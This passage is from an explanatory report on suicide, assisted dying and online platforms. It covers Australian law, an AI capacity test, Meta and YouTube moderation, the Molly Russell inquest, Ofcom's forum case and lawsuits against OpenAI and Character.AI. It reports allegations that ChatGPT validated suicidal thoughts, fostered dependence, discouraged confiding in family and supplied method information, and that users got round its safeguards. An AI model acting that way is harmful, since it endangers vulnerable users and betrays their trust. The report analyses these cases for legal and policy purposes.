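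Patients in regional and rural areas are affected most. Del Villar and colleagues counted only 92 doctors in regional and rural Victoria who were trained to assess patients. Western Australia and Tasmania included telehealth provisions in their own laws, but the federal offences override those too.

Attempts to change the law have failed so far. Queensland requested a change in 2021, when the federal government had no plans to amend the offences, according to Ferris (2023), writing for Australia's Parliamentary Library. In August 2026 the House of Representatives voted 74 to 12 to end debate on an independent MP's bill. A similar bill in the Senate has not progressed. Go Gentle Australia's *'An issue of equity'* reports that the health ministers of four states and the Australian Capital Territory wrote to the federal government in late October. The governing Labor Party's conference supports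 reform, but the prime minister opposes it.

The ministers want the federal definition of suicide to exclude conduct that a state or territory assisted-dying law authorises. That exclusion looks narrow enough to keep the original protection, since no state law authorises a website to give strangers instructions. The main drafting difficulty is that state laws differ, so the same phone call could be an offence in one state and lawful in another. Justice Abraham thought it implausible that parliament intended that result in 2005, but parliament could choose it now.

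The ruling gives an AI developer little reason to withhold information about eligibility. Explaining the rules accurately, with no intention of encouraging a death, is very different from the conduct the offences describe. Giving instructions on a method is much closer to that conduct, even when a user says that a doctor has approved them.

### Software that assesses capacity

Philip Nitschke proposes an AI capacity test that would take over one of the main checks in regulated assisted dying. He has linked the plan to a device called Sarco. According to Farrant, anyone who passed would have 24 hours to use the device before having to retake the test. Nitschke hopes to run the software alongside psychiatric reviews at first.

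The plan would replace much more than the psychiatrist's opinion. Under the laws that Del Villar and colleagues studied, a patient makes three requests over at least nine days, which allows time for a temporary crisis to pass. Two doctors also check the diagnosis and whether the request is voluntary. A person can have capacity and still be under pressure from a relative, or be unaware of a treatment that would help. Even a perfectly accurate interview would miss both problems if it measured only capacity.

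It would also be hard to show that the software measured capacity well. *Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence in medical decision making* notes that capacity assessments have no universal objective standard. This supports Nitschke's complaint that psychiatrists disagree, but it also leaves no agreed set of right answers for testing software that would replace them. Researchers could measure how often the software agreed with a panel of experienced assessors. They could not rely on learning from its worst mistakes by following up the people it wrongly approved, because those people might be dead.

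Critics quoted by Farrant fear that such a system could mistake emotional distress for informed consent. A severely depressed person may speak clearly, understand the facts and give consistent reasons, while hopelessness distorts how they weigh those facts. A human assessor can miss this too, but can speak to the family doctor, review the treatment history and see the person again the following week.

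*Ethical considerations* describes a more limited role for AI, in which it gives clinicians additional insights but is unlikely to replace them soon. For example, it could flag that a patient had given conflicting answers in two interviews and leave the assessor to find out why. That might make human assessments more consistent without letting software approve an assisted death.

Regulators have been unsympathetic to Nitschke's approach. Police arrested several people after Sarco was first used, in Switzerland in September 2024, and the authorities later said the device was incompatible with Swiss law. By January 2026 prosecutors had not decided whether to bring charges. A general-purpose chatbot has even less basis for judging capacity, so it should decline if a user asks it to confirm that they are competent to choose death.

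### What developers publish and researchers test

There seems to be little published evidence on how chatbots answer questions about assisted dying. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor Meta's Llama Guard has a category for regulated assisted dying, so developers who rely on them have to decide separately how to handle questions about eligibility.

The nearest test is *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025), which asked OpenAI's GPT-4o questions designed to expose bias about palliative and end-of-life care. A substantial proportion of the answers were biased, including answers about pain management, access to care, planning ahead and where people would prefer to die. The bias affected how the model treated age, ethnicity and diagnosis. Because the test used an older model and such questions, it can't show how often current chatbots give biased answers. It does suggest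 that an answer without method information can still harm someone, for example by assuming that an elderly patient would want less treatment.

Better tests are needed to show whether a chatbot's high refusal rate protects people or keeps dying patients from learning about lawful care. Developers could write pairs of similarly worded questions, one about the legal process and one about the method, and put each pair to the chatbot as a patient, a carer and a distressed young adult. Clinicians and lawyers from each jurisdiction would check whether the chatbot explained the process correctly, withheld the method and detected the distress. Developers would need to repeat the legal questions whenever the law changed, starting with Victoria's changes in April 2027.

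## Forums, social media and search engines

Other people may read and copy a harmful post before a moderator at a forum or social network sees it, so removing the post still leaves the moderator to find any copies. A chatbot's developer, by contrast, can retrain the model to change its answers to everyone who asks a similar question.

### What a platform can do with someone else's post

Suppose a man writes a long, hopeful post about the year after his suicide attempt, in which one sentence explains how he made the attempt. A chatbot writing such a story could leave that sentence out. A social network can't rewrite his post, so it usually has to choose between leaving the sentence up and hiding the whole post from some or all readers. Hiding it protects readers who might have imitated him, but it also keeps the story from readers it could have helped, and he may feel punished for speaking.

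Platforms can limit a post's reach without removing it. They can stop recommending it, so that few people see it unless they look for it. They can also restrict it to adults, cover it with a warning or block it in a particular country. Platforms can also show a helpline to someone searching for suicide-related content. YouTube's *Crisis resource panels* describes a panel that may appear beside videos or search results about suicide, and a pause page that may come up before the results. Users can't currently dismiss the panel, although they can dismiss Claude's banner.

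All of these measures leave the post in place, where people can keep reading it for years, whereas a chatbot's bad answer reaches one user unless that user passes it on.

### What Meta and YouTube allow

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, bans encouragement and instructions but lets people talk about their own suicidal thoughts. The table summarises Meta's *Suicide, Self-Injury, and Eating Disorders* policy as of October 2026.

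| Content | Meta's response |
| --- | --- |
| Encouragement or instructions, including in memes and other fiction | Removes it |
| A user's statement that they are suicidal, or a vague hint of it | Limits it to adults and offers the user sources of help |
| A story that describes a suicide in some detail | Limits it to adults |
| A recovery post that shows healed injuries | Limits it to adults, behind a warning screen |
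| Images of an assisted death in a medical setting | Limits them to adults, behind a warning screen |
| A livestream in which someone says they intend to attempt suicide | Leaves it running, but stops it if an attempt begins |

Disclosures and accounts of recovery are allowed because they can bring help. Facebook reported in *Partnering with Experts to Protect People from Self-Harm and Suicide* (2019) that the experts it consulted wanted people to be able to admit to suicidal thoughts, because doing so often connects them with support. Deleting every such post would also hide the warning from the friends most likely to act on it. Meta's rule on livestreams follows the same reasoning, since a friend or relative has more time to call for help while the person is still talking. The experts also warned that graphic images of self-harm can promote it even when the person posting them is recovering,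 so the company banned those images in every context.

The third row of the table is harder to defend. A story whose details go beyond naming the act may describe the method, which WHO asks journalists to leave out for readers of any age. Meta bans instructions, but readers can also learn a method from a story that isn't written as instructions.

Meta also says it will contact emergency services if its staff are worried about immediate harm. OpenAI's privacy argument against doing so is weaker for posts shared with others, although a false alarm can still send police to someone's home.

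YouTube gives its moderators more discretion. Its *Suicide, self-harm, and eating disorders policy* restricts suicide notes and footage of attempts that lack sufficient context. In some cases, the company considers whether a video is educational, documentary, scientific or artistic before deciding to allow it, age-restrict it, remove it or add a crisis panel. This discretion can keep a good documentary online, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether YouTube treated two similar videos the same way.

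### Errors in both directions

Platforms remove some posts that their rules allow. In *Eating Disorder Awareness Posts* (2025), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overturned two removals made under the policy that also covers suicide. One post was a personal account of living with an eating disorder, which Meta's automated system flagged more than two years after the user posted it. The other was a mental health professional's advice on how to talk about other people's weight. A reviewer judged that it encouraged eating disorders, and Meta barred its author from livestreaming and advertising for 30 days.

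Both users appealed, and in both cases the first reviewer found nothing wrong with the post. The images then failed to load for a second reviewer, and Meta let the removals stand. It restored the posts only after the Board had taken up the cases. Two cases can't show how often such mistakes happen, and neither concerned suicide. The Board has repeatedly asked Meta to publish its error rates by country and language. Meta also answered none of the Board's 14 questions about these cases.

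In January 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH, 2025) reported in a study about eating disorders that YouTube was applying crisis panels in only two of the 27 EU countries. For suicide and self-harm, YouTube says panels are available in "a number of countries in Europe", so it is unclear how many Europeans would see one.

### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. At the inquest in September 2022, the coroner, Andrew Walker, found that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. He concluded that what she had seen online probably contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". The family's solicitors, Leigh Day, give the full finding in *Molly Russell’s family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022).

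Of the 16,300 posts she saved, shared or liked on Instagram in her last six months, 2,100, or about one in eight, concerned depression, self-harm or suicide (Malay Mail, 2023). Walker was particularly concerned that recommendation algorithms had produced what he called "binge periods", in which she received a run of images, videos and text, some of which she had not asked for. Some posts romanticised self-harm, and others discouraged her from talking to people who might have helped.

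A Meta executive, Elizabeth Lagone, told the inquest that most of the posts were safe and conceded that two had broken Instagram's rules. Pinterest's Judson Hoffman admitted that his site had not been safe when Molly used it. Lagone was defending the posts by the standard moderators use, comparing one post at a time with a written rule. But a sad drawing that would not affect most teenagers may affect a depressed girl when it is the fortieth she has seen that evening. A platform can enforce its rules on every post and still recommend a harmful sequence, much as a chatbot's replies can each be acceptable while the conversation goes badly.

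An inquest examines one death and can't show what would have happened if she had seen other posts. "More than minimal" is also a low threshold. Walker's finding therefore doesn't measure how recommendations affect teenagers in general. However, he and an independent child psychologist had seen the material itself, while most research on the subject is done without that access.

The following month, Walker sent a formal report to the government and four companies. The official entry, *Molly Russell* (Walker, 2022), lists the companies as Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter. Walker asked the government to consider an independent regulator, age checks, separate platforms for children and adults, and a review of how algorithms select content, according to Leigh Day's *Molly Russell coroner calls on social media companies to take action* (2022). The recipients had 56 days to reply, but a coroner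 can't make a company change anything.

Instagram made its main changes before the inquest, after Molly's death became widely known and caused an outcry. LSE (2022), a London School of Economics blog, lists a ban on graphic images and new information about help for people who make certain searches. Facebook's *Tightening Our Policies and Expanding Resources to Prevent Suicide and Self-Harm* (2019) adds that Instagram stopped recommending this type of content in Explore, the part of the app that suggests posts from strangers. After the inquest, Molly's father, Ian Russell, said he saw no "significant change in direction" from Meta.

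A later test by the Molly Rose Foundation, the charity her family set up, supports him. The foundation opened accounts as a 15-year-old girl and engaged with posts about suicide, self-harm and depression. LBC reported that the foundation judged 97% of the recommended videos it watched on Instagram Reels, and 96% of those on TikTok, to be harmful. An average teenager would see far fewer, because the foundation had already engaged with posts on the subject. But Molly had also shown an interest in it, and Walker had warned about systems that respond to such interest by recommending more of the same. The test took place a few weeks before the child-protection duties in the UK's Online Safety Act took effect in July 2025, so it can serve as a baseline for judging their effect.

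### When AI writes the post or the search result

Meta's *Community Standards* apply to AI-generated content as well as to what people write, but some of the reasons behind the rules don't hold when software wrote the post. A network allows a disclosure partly because the person who wrote it may need help, and nobody needs help if software invented the person. An invented recovery story is a harder case. It might encourage readers, but they would be relying on a survivor who doesn't exist and might feel deceived on finding out. A network could reasonably protect only recovery stories from real people, although it may struggle to tell which those are.

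AI also makes it easy to produce many versions of the same harmful text. Moderators often find copies of a banned image or document by matching them to the original, which works less well if each copy is worded differently.

A search engine that lists links points to pages other people wrote, and the company can remove a link or show a crisis number above the results. If it replaces the links with a summary, its own model writes the text, and the company's task becomes much like a chatbot developer's. The summary may leave out the warning or helpline that a responsible page put beside a sensitive fact. It may also combine details from several pages, none of which would have been much use alone. Removing a dangerous site from the results isn't enough if the model can still draw on it for the summary.

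A summary can also be safer than a list of links, because a search engine can write the summary as a safe completion but can't rewrite the pages it links to. Little published research seems to test whether summaries are safer or more dangerous in practice. Researchers could test this fairly easily by putting RAND's 30 questions to search engines and recording the summary, links and crisis panel separately.

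### The forum that Ofcom investigated

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers forums and some chatbots. Ofcom's first investigation under the Act concerned a suicide discussion forum run from the United States. Ofcom doesn't name the forum, but the Molly Rose Foundation links it with more than 130 deaths in the UK.

Ofcom's *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum* (2025) explains that providers had until 16 March 2025 to assess the risk of users encountering illegal content. From the next day, they also had to take proportionate measures to keep people from encountering it, remove it swiftly once they knew of it, and give users an easy way to report it and complain. These duties concern how a service operates, and a single bad post does not by itself breach them. Illegal content includes material that amounts to the offence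 of intentionally encouraging or assisting suicide. Ofcom considers that specific, practical information about methods is likely to count as assistance if someone posts it with that intent. A reply urging a suicidal person to go ahead can count as encouragement.

Ofcom opened its investigation into the forum's provider on 9 April 2025. The provider argued that UK rules did not apply to a US-based business, but on 1 July it began blocking UK visitors. In November, Samaritans found that people in the UK could still open a copy of the forum at another address. The copy went offline soon after Ofcom raised it with the provider, but Ofcom no longer trusted the block and made the investigation a priority. It issued a provisional decision (Ofcom, 2026) in February 2026.

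On 13 May, Ofcom fined the forum's provider £950,000. Ofcom (2026) had found guides to suicide methods on the forum throughout its investigation, some of them years old. The provider had pinned or reposted many of them, so it could not claim to be unaware of them. Some registered users in the UK could also still log in. Ofcom gave the provider ten working days to comply and began preparing to ask a court to make internet companies block the site.

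Ofcom never applied for a court order to block the suicide forum. The provider closed the remaining access route for registered users, and on 20 July Ofcom (2026) announced that it had exhausted its legal options. A court can order a block only while a provider is breaking its duties, and Ofcom could find no other change by the provider that would further restrict UK access without affecting users elsewhere. The provider had not paid its fine, but non-payment is not a ground for a block. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK watchdog's online suicide forum enforcement hits jurisdictional limits* that campaigners condemned the outcome.

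### What blocking by country can and cannot do

The block keeps out the vast majority of people in the UK, including someone who hears of the forum during a crisis and tries to look at it. If suicidal crises pass and small obstacles can deter people, the block could save lives, though nobody has yet measured whether it has. Ofcom knows of a very small number of existing users who can still get in for technical reasons, and people in other countries can read the same guides as before.

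The main weakness of the provider's UK block is that the provider could remove it at any time. Internet companies would control a court-ordered block, but the provider avoided one by blocking UK users itself. Ofcom now has to keep checking that the block is in place, and would have to establish a new breach before going to court.

Major search engines have removed links to the forum without a court order, making it harder to find by accident. Ofcom has told internet providers that its guidance on net neutrality, the equal treatment of internet traffic, doesn't prevent them from including suicide material in their content filters.

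In October 2026 Ofcom's head of online safety suggested changes to the law in a letter to a House of Lords committee (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). Under these changes, courts could make an order in advance that would cover a site if it dropped its block, extend an order to new copies of a site without another hearing, and block a service that refused to pay a fine, which would give overseas providers a reason to pay. By then Ofcom had issued 31 fines under the Act, worth over £7 million, and had collected £135,000 from two providers, less than 2% of the total.

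An order made in advance would restrict a site that was no longer breaking UK law, which raises a real free-expression objection. Such an order seems easier to justify against a provider that has pinned illegal guides and failed to maintain an earlier block than against one that corrected a mistake. Parliament could limit the power to the first kind of provider.

### Encouraging and assisting in US law

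The First Amendment prevents US governments from punishing much of what the UK offence covers. The leading example is the Minnesota case of William Melchert-Dinkel, who posed online as a suicidal young nurse and befriended people on suicide websites. Two of them, Mark Drybrough in England and Nadia Kajouji in Canada, died by suicide. A trial court convicted Melchert-Dinkel under a law against intentionally advising, encouraging or assisting another person's suicide.

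The state's Supreme Court reversed the convictions in 2014 (FindLaw, *State of Minnesota v. William Francis Melchert–Dinkel*). It rejected prosecutors' argument that his messages fell into categories of speech that the Constitution doesn't protect. Two of the categories, incitement and speech that forms part of a crime, require an unlawful act, and suicide was not a crime in any of the places involved. The messages were not fraud either, even though he lied in them, because he had gained nothing of material value from them.

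The court could still uphold the law if it served a compelling interest and restricted no more speech than necessary. Preserving life was plainly a compelling interest, so the outcome depended on how much speech each verb covered. The court read "assist" as giving a particular person what they need to die by suicide, and held that speech alone, such as instructions on a method, could qualify. The link between such speech and a death was direct enough to justify a ban. "Advise" and "encourage" covered much more speech, including general discussion and the view that suicide can be acceptable, so the court struck them out.

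One judge agreed with the majority about those two words but thought that assisting should require something more concrete than speech, such as supplying materials. He warned that the law might otherwise criminalize people who publish books. The majority answered that the law covered only speech aimed at a specific individual.

The case went back to the trial court. In December 2015, an appeals court upheld Melchert-Dinkel's conviction for assisting Drybrough's suicide but reversed his conviction for attempting to assist Kajouji's, CBS News reported in *Court Affirms Minn. Man's Assisting-Suicide Conviction*. The rulings may have differed because Melchert-Dinkel had given Drybrough instructions, while Kajouji followed her own plan.

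The ruling binds only Minnesota's courts, but its reasoning helps explain why a forum can operate in the US with content that is illegal in the UK. A guide pinned for every visitor is not aimed at a specific person, so it would probably fall outside Minnesota's law, but the English offence does not require a specific target. The First Amendment does not stop private companies from removing such material, so Meta can ban posts that encourage suicide even where Minnesota could not punish the people who wrote them.

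A chatbot's reply is closer to Melchert-Dinkel's messages than to a pinned guide, because the chatbot writes it for one person. But Minnesota's law also requires intent, so a prosecutor would have to show that a person or company meant to help the user die.

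## Lawsuits over deaths

Most US lawsuits filed by families against chatbot developers over deaths rest on negligence and product liability, so they depend on whether the company was careless or its chatbot was unsafe. Unlike a prosecutor in Minnesota, the families do not have to prove that the company meant anyone to die. As of early December 2026, no jury seems to have decided one of these cases, and the families' accounts of the conversations remain allegations.

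### What a family has to prove

In California, where most of the suits against OpenAI are pending, relatives usually sue both for their own loss and on behalf of the person who died. To win a negligence claim, they must show that the developer owed the person a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the death, and that they suffered harm the law compensates, such as the loss of companionship or financial support.

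People generally have no legal duty to prevent a stranger's suicide, though a psychiatric hospital has one towards its patients. Mehrotra, the Brown University physician, said in *Parents suing OpenAI and Sam Altman allege ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) that he has a responsibility to intervene when he thinks someone is at high risk. Chatbots have no equivalent responsibility. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a young man had no duty to prevent his suicide. The court worried that such a duty might deter people from seeking help because they feared a counsellor would have them committed. OpenAI can argue that a chatbot is more like a pastor than a hospital, but families can reply that the pastors were not selling anything and that a company must take reasonable care in designing its products.

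Product liability avoids some of this argument because a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. In California a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the family shows that the design caused the harm, the maker has to justify the design. A family can also claim that the maker failed to warn of a risk it knew about or could have known about.

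These stricter rules apply only to products, and OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. California courts have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The law firm Epstein Becker Green notes that a jury has since applied product liability reasoning to the design of algorithms. If OpenAI won the argument, that would not end the cases, because service providers can be negligent too. It could also expose OpenAI to claims that it provides professional services without a licence. In a separate case about legal advice, an insurer treats ChatGPT as a service and accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence. A family could try a similar argument about a chatbot that acted as a therapist.

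Even if ChatGPT is a product, a design defect may be hard to prove, a problem that National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) discusses for language models. OpenAI's engineers did not write the sentence that a family objects to, so the family has to connect that sentence to a choice the company made, such as how to train the model or when to release it. The family will usually also want to show that a safer alternative existed.

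To prove causation, the family must convince a jury that the chatbot was more likely than not a substantial factor in the death, though it need not have been the only one. General statistics would rarely settle this, even if researchers had them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four in every 100,000 people in similar distress would die without a chatbot and six would die with one. The chatbot would be responsible for two of every six deaths among its users, so the odds would be two to one that any given user who died would have died anyway. The statistics alone would be enough only if the chatbot more than doubled the risk. Families therefore rely on chat logs to show what the person asked, how the chatbot replied, and how much time passed before the death.

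### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes's summary of the complaint. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco that August. According to their lawyers, Edelson (2026), the parents allege that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him specific information about methods.

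The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nobody stepped in. Most flags are false alarms, so a single flag is weak evidence, but hundreds on one account over several months are much stronger evidence. If the parents prove this, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that it could not have known Adam was in danger.

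In October 2025 the parents amended their complaint to accuse OpenAI of intentional misconduct. They said that before Adam died, the company had relaxed its written rules so that the model would continue conversations about self-harm, which it had previously refused.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer the following month. It said ChatGPT had urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use. Those terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI attributed any harm at least partly to his misuse of ChatGPT.

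The referrals are evidence in OpenAI's favour if they appear in the logs, but they don't disprove the allegation about methods, because a reply can contain both a referral and method information. A jury would have to consider what else the replies contained.

### Terms of use and the user's own act

OpenAI has relied on its terms before, in a Georgia defamation suit over a false accusation that ChatGPT had invented. It pointed to its warning that the chatbot "is not fully reliable" (Ballard Spahr, 2024). The judge let the case continue at first, but OpenAI won it in 2025, partly because a reader who had seen the warnings would not have taken the accusation as fact. A warning about accuracy is much less useful against the Raines, because the accuracy of information about a method can be what makes it dangerous.

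The rule about parental permission also has weaknesses. Minors in California can usually cancel their contracts, and a manufacturer has to allow for foreseeable misuse, such as teenagers using a homework tool without asking their parents. The rule against getting round safeguards is a better argument for OpenAI, particularly if the logs show that Adam did so deliberately. But OpenAI has safeguards because it expects some people in crisis to ask for methods, and a jury could conclude that the safeguards were too easy to get round.

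A related defence is that suicide is the person's own act, so the developer did not legally cause the death. US courts traditionally accepted this argument in most cases. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court said that someone who was only careless is generally not liable if the person who died understood what they were doing and could have stopped themselves, but someone who meant to cause serious distress can be liable if that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. Families therefore have a reason to allege intent, as the Raines now do.

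Families can also argue that a suicide does not break the chain of causation when the defendant should have guarded against suicide. For example, a hospital that leaves a suicidal patient unsupervised can't excuse itself by saying that the patient chose to die. Whether that reasoning applies to a chatbot depends on the question of duty discussed earlier.

### Immunity for content that others provide

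Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, generally prevents US courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It is the main reason people in the United States can rarely sue a forum over its users' posts. OpenAI cited it in its answer to the Raines' lawsuit.

Section 230 does not protect a company from claims about content that it helped to create or develop, even in part, which is a difficulty for OpenAI because ChatGPT wrote the replies. A developer can argue that its model is a sophisticated tool for passing on information from others, since it learned from other people's writing and answers whatever the user asks. That argument is much more plausible when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word than when it composes advice for one person from everything he has told it. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law,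 have both said that it does not cover generative AI. No appeals court seems to have decided the question.

### Garcia and the speech defence

Developers can also argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's replies as speech. One helpful precedent is *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), in which a California appeals court dismissed a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had died by suicide after listening to an Ozzy Osbourne album. The court held that the Constitution protected the songs and that the musician and record company could not have foreseen the death. But Osbourne recorded the album for the public and knew nothing about that listener, while a chatbot responds to one user and may have months of that person's messages to draw on.

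Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after using the companion app Character.AI. She sued its maker, Character Technologies, and Google in federal court in Florida. Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that its users had a First Amendment right to receive what the app's characters said. The court was the first to consider this argument in a case about a chatbot and a suicide.

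In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She left that question open until the parties had produced evidence. Tech Justice Law, a nonprofit that represented Garcia, went further than the judge when it summarised the ruling as meaning that such output is not protected speech, because no human intends what it expresses.

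The judge also had to decide whether Character.AI was a product, a question discussed by the law firm Winston & Strawn. She ruled that it was, insofar as Garcia's complaints concerned the app's design and not ideas the characters expressed. Complaints that an app fails to check ages, or has a memory built to create intimacy, are clearly about design. Complaints about information on suicide methods are harder to classify that way, because the harm comes from what the words say. The Raines would have to argue that the defect was the lack of a safeguard that would have stopped the reply.

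In July 2025 the judge refused to let the company appeal early, according to a George Mason University presentation on chatbot liability (2026). In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The settlement means no higher court will review the ruling, which does not bind the California judges hearing the cases against OpenAI.

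### The later suits

Seven suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager. Fortune (2025) reported that four of the seven had died by suicide, and that the plaintiffs accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. The parents of one of the four, 23-year-old Zane Shamblin, allege that the upgrade to GPT-4o led to his mental illness and death, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

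The suits now allege several kinds of harm, each difficult to prove for a different reason. Many allege more than one.

| Main allegation | Examples | What is hard to prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave method information | Raine | That the person would have lived without it |
| Validated or romanticised a wish to die | Carrier, Habib | Where sympathy became encouragement |
| Made the user emotionally dependent | Gray | That the design, not existing loneliness or illness, caused the dependence |
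| Fed delusions or mania | Hill, Works | That the illness would not have developed anyway |
| Contributed to violence against someone else | Two suits over the death of Suzanne Adams | That OpenAI could foresee harm to a person who wasn't the user |
| Harmed children or misled the public about safety | Florida and eight other states | That OpenAI's claims were misleading |

Kristie Carrier, a Canadian, sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the death of her 24-year-old daughter, Alice. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) reports her claim that Alice disclosed suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times and that OpenAI's systems never flagged the conversations for human review. The Raines, by contrast, say that the system detected the danger but nobody acted. ChatGPT suggested crisis lines to Alice but allegedly agreed when she said they were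 no help. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said the version Alice used was no longer available.

Stephanie Gray's lawsuit over the death of her son Austin Gordon, 40, focuses on the features that allegedly made him rely on ChatGPT. Cole (2026) reports in *Tell Everyone* that these include sycophancy, human-like mannerisms, and a memory that carried personal details between conversations.

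The suit over 15-year-old Mathias Habib, who died in Lebanon in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him in a less obvious way, by introducing existential themes unprompted and romanticising death. His father says in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT persuaded his son that a person of his character was bound to suffer. A filter that looked only for method information would probably have missed most of this. The family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) filed two other suits at the same time, for people who say ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis and who are now recovering. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes the claim of another plaintiff, a man with bipolar disorder who survived a suicide attempt that he says ChatGPT encouraged.

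Some of these complaints also accuse OpenAI of manslaughter or of deliberately encouraging suicide. Families can't prosecute anyone, but they can argue that breaking a criminal law is evidence of negligence. California makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. Minnesota's Supreme Court struck "advise" and "encourage" from that state's law, and OpenAI could challenge those words in California's law on the same grounds.

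Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the October suits mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful, partly because they promoted suicide or failed to discourage it. The states' task is easier in one respect, because a claim about misleading statements does not require them to show that ChatGPT caused a particular death. The states filed separately, so nine state courts may answer much the same questions differently.

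### Where the cases stand

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate twelve of the California suits, including *Raine*, so that one judge could manage them. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The Raines had sued more than two months before most of the other plaintiffs and had reason to fear delay. The order paused every case until a trial judge took over.

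By July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the new judge to expect 50 or more. The litigation could last for years, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 suits, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, and the product-or-service question was still in dispute, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026). *Raine* is one of the 33 and does not appear to have a trial date or a settlement.

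A federal court may rule first on some of these issues. Suzanne Adams's son killed her and then died by suicide in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in state court (Fortune, 2025), and her son's estate brought a separate federal case. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to pause that case until the state court finished. He refused in April 2026, the Daily Journal reported, partly because a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about. OpenAI might have known that ChatGPT could contribute to self-harm but not that it could contribute to violence against others, or the reverse.

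### Foreseeability and the pressure to refuse

The families' best argument is that OpenAI had reason to expect this kind of harm. They point to the alleged internal warnings and the flagged messages. OpenAI also found that GPT-4o was too sycophantic, and acknowledged after Adam's death that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. That acknowledgment supports the families' argument only if OpenAI knew of the weakness before he died, or would have found it through proper testing.

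OpenAI can respond that knowing some users will die by suicide is different from knowing which ones. It made a similar argument in a case about a mass shooting, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The argument is weaker when the user has repeatedly disclosed suicidal thoughts than when he has hidden them or said he was writing a story.

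The main objection to liability is that it may lead developers to make chatbots refuse all discussion of suicide, as Mehrotra feared. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot which keeps talking to suicidal users prevents ten deaths a year and contributes to two. The families of those two people might win $10 million each. If the company made the chatbot refuse, it would save $20 million, but eight more people would die each year. Hardly anyone would sue over the additional deaths, because nobody can tell which people a longer conversation would have saved.

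Under California's risk-benefit test, OpenAI could present evidence that ChatGPT's conversations help many people in crisis. That would give developers a good reason to measure these benefits, which few have done publicly. Such evidence would not fully protect them, because a family can instead argue that the chatbot was less safe than an ordinary user would expect.

The effect on refusals also depends on what courts punish. A developer worried about liability for method information can have its model withhold that information and continue the conversation, as in a safe completion. Liability for "validation" is harder to avoid, because acknowledging someone's pain is part of good crisis care and a lawyer may later call it encouragement. Carrier is seeking a court order that would make ChatGPT automatically end conversations about self-harm. Such an order might have protected Alice from the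 replies described in her mother's complaint, but it would also cut off users who have told nobody else.

So far the lawsuits do not seem to have made chatbots refuse all questions about suicide. Seven months after the Raines sued, the apps in RAND's audit still answered almost all of the safest questions. OpenAI has added safeguards, such as trusted contacts, that let the conversation continue. But no developer has lost one of these cases at trial, and a large verdict could change what developers' lawyers recommend. If a jury blamed a company for giving method information after clear signs of danger, developers could test for that failure and fix it. If the jury blamed the company simply for talking to someone who later died, refusing to discuss suicide would be the easiest way to avoid another suit.

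## What laws require of chatbot developers

In a lawsuit, a judge or jury decides after a death what the developer should have done. New York and California have begun to set duties in advance, and Canada's parliament is considering a bill that would go further. All these measures require chatbots to direct suicidal users to crisis services, but none sets a minimum success rate.

| Measure | Who must comply | Start | Enforcement |
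| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York's AI companion law | Operators of AI companions | 5 November 2025 | Attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |
| California's SB 243 | Anyone who offers companion chatbots to users in the state | 1 January 2026; annual reports from 1 July 2027 | Injured people can sue |
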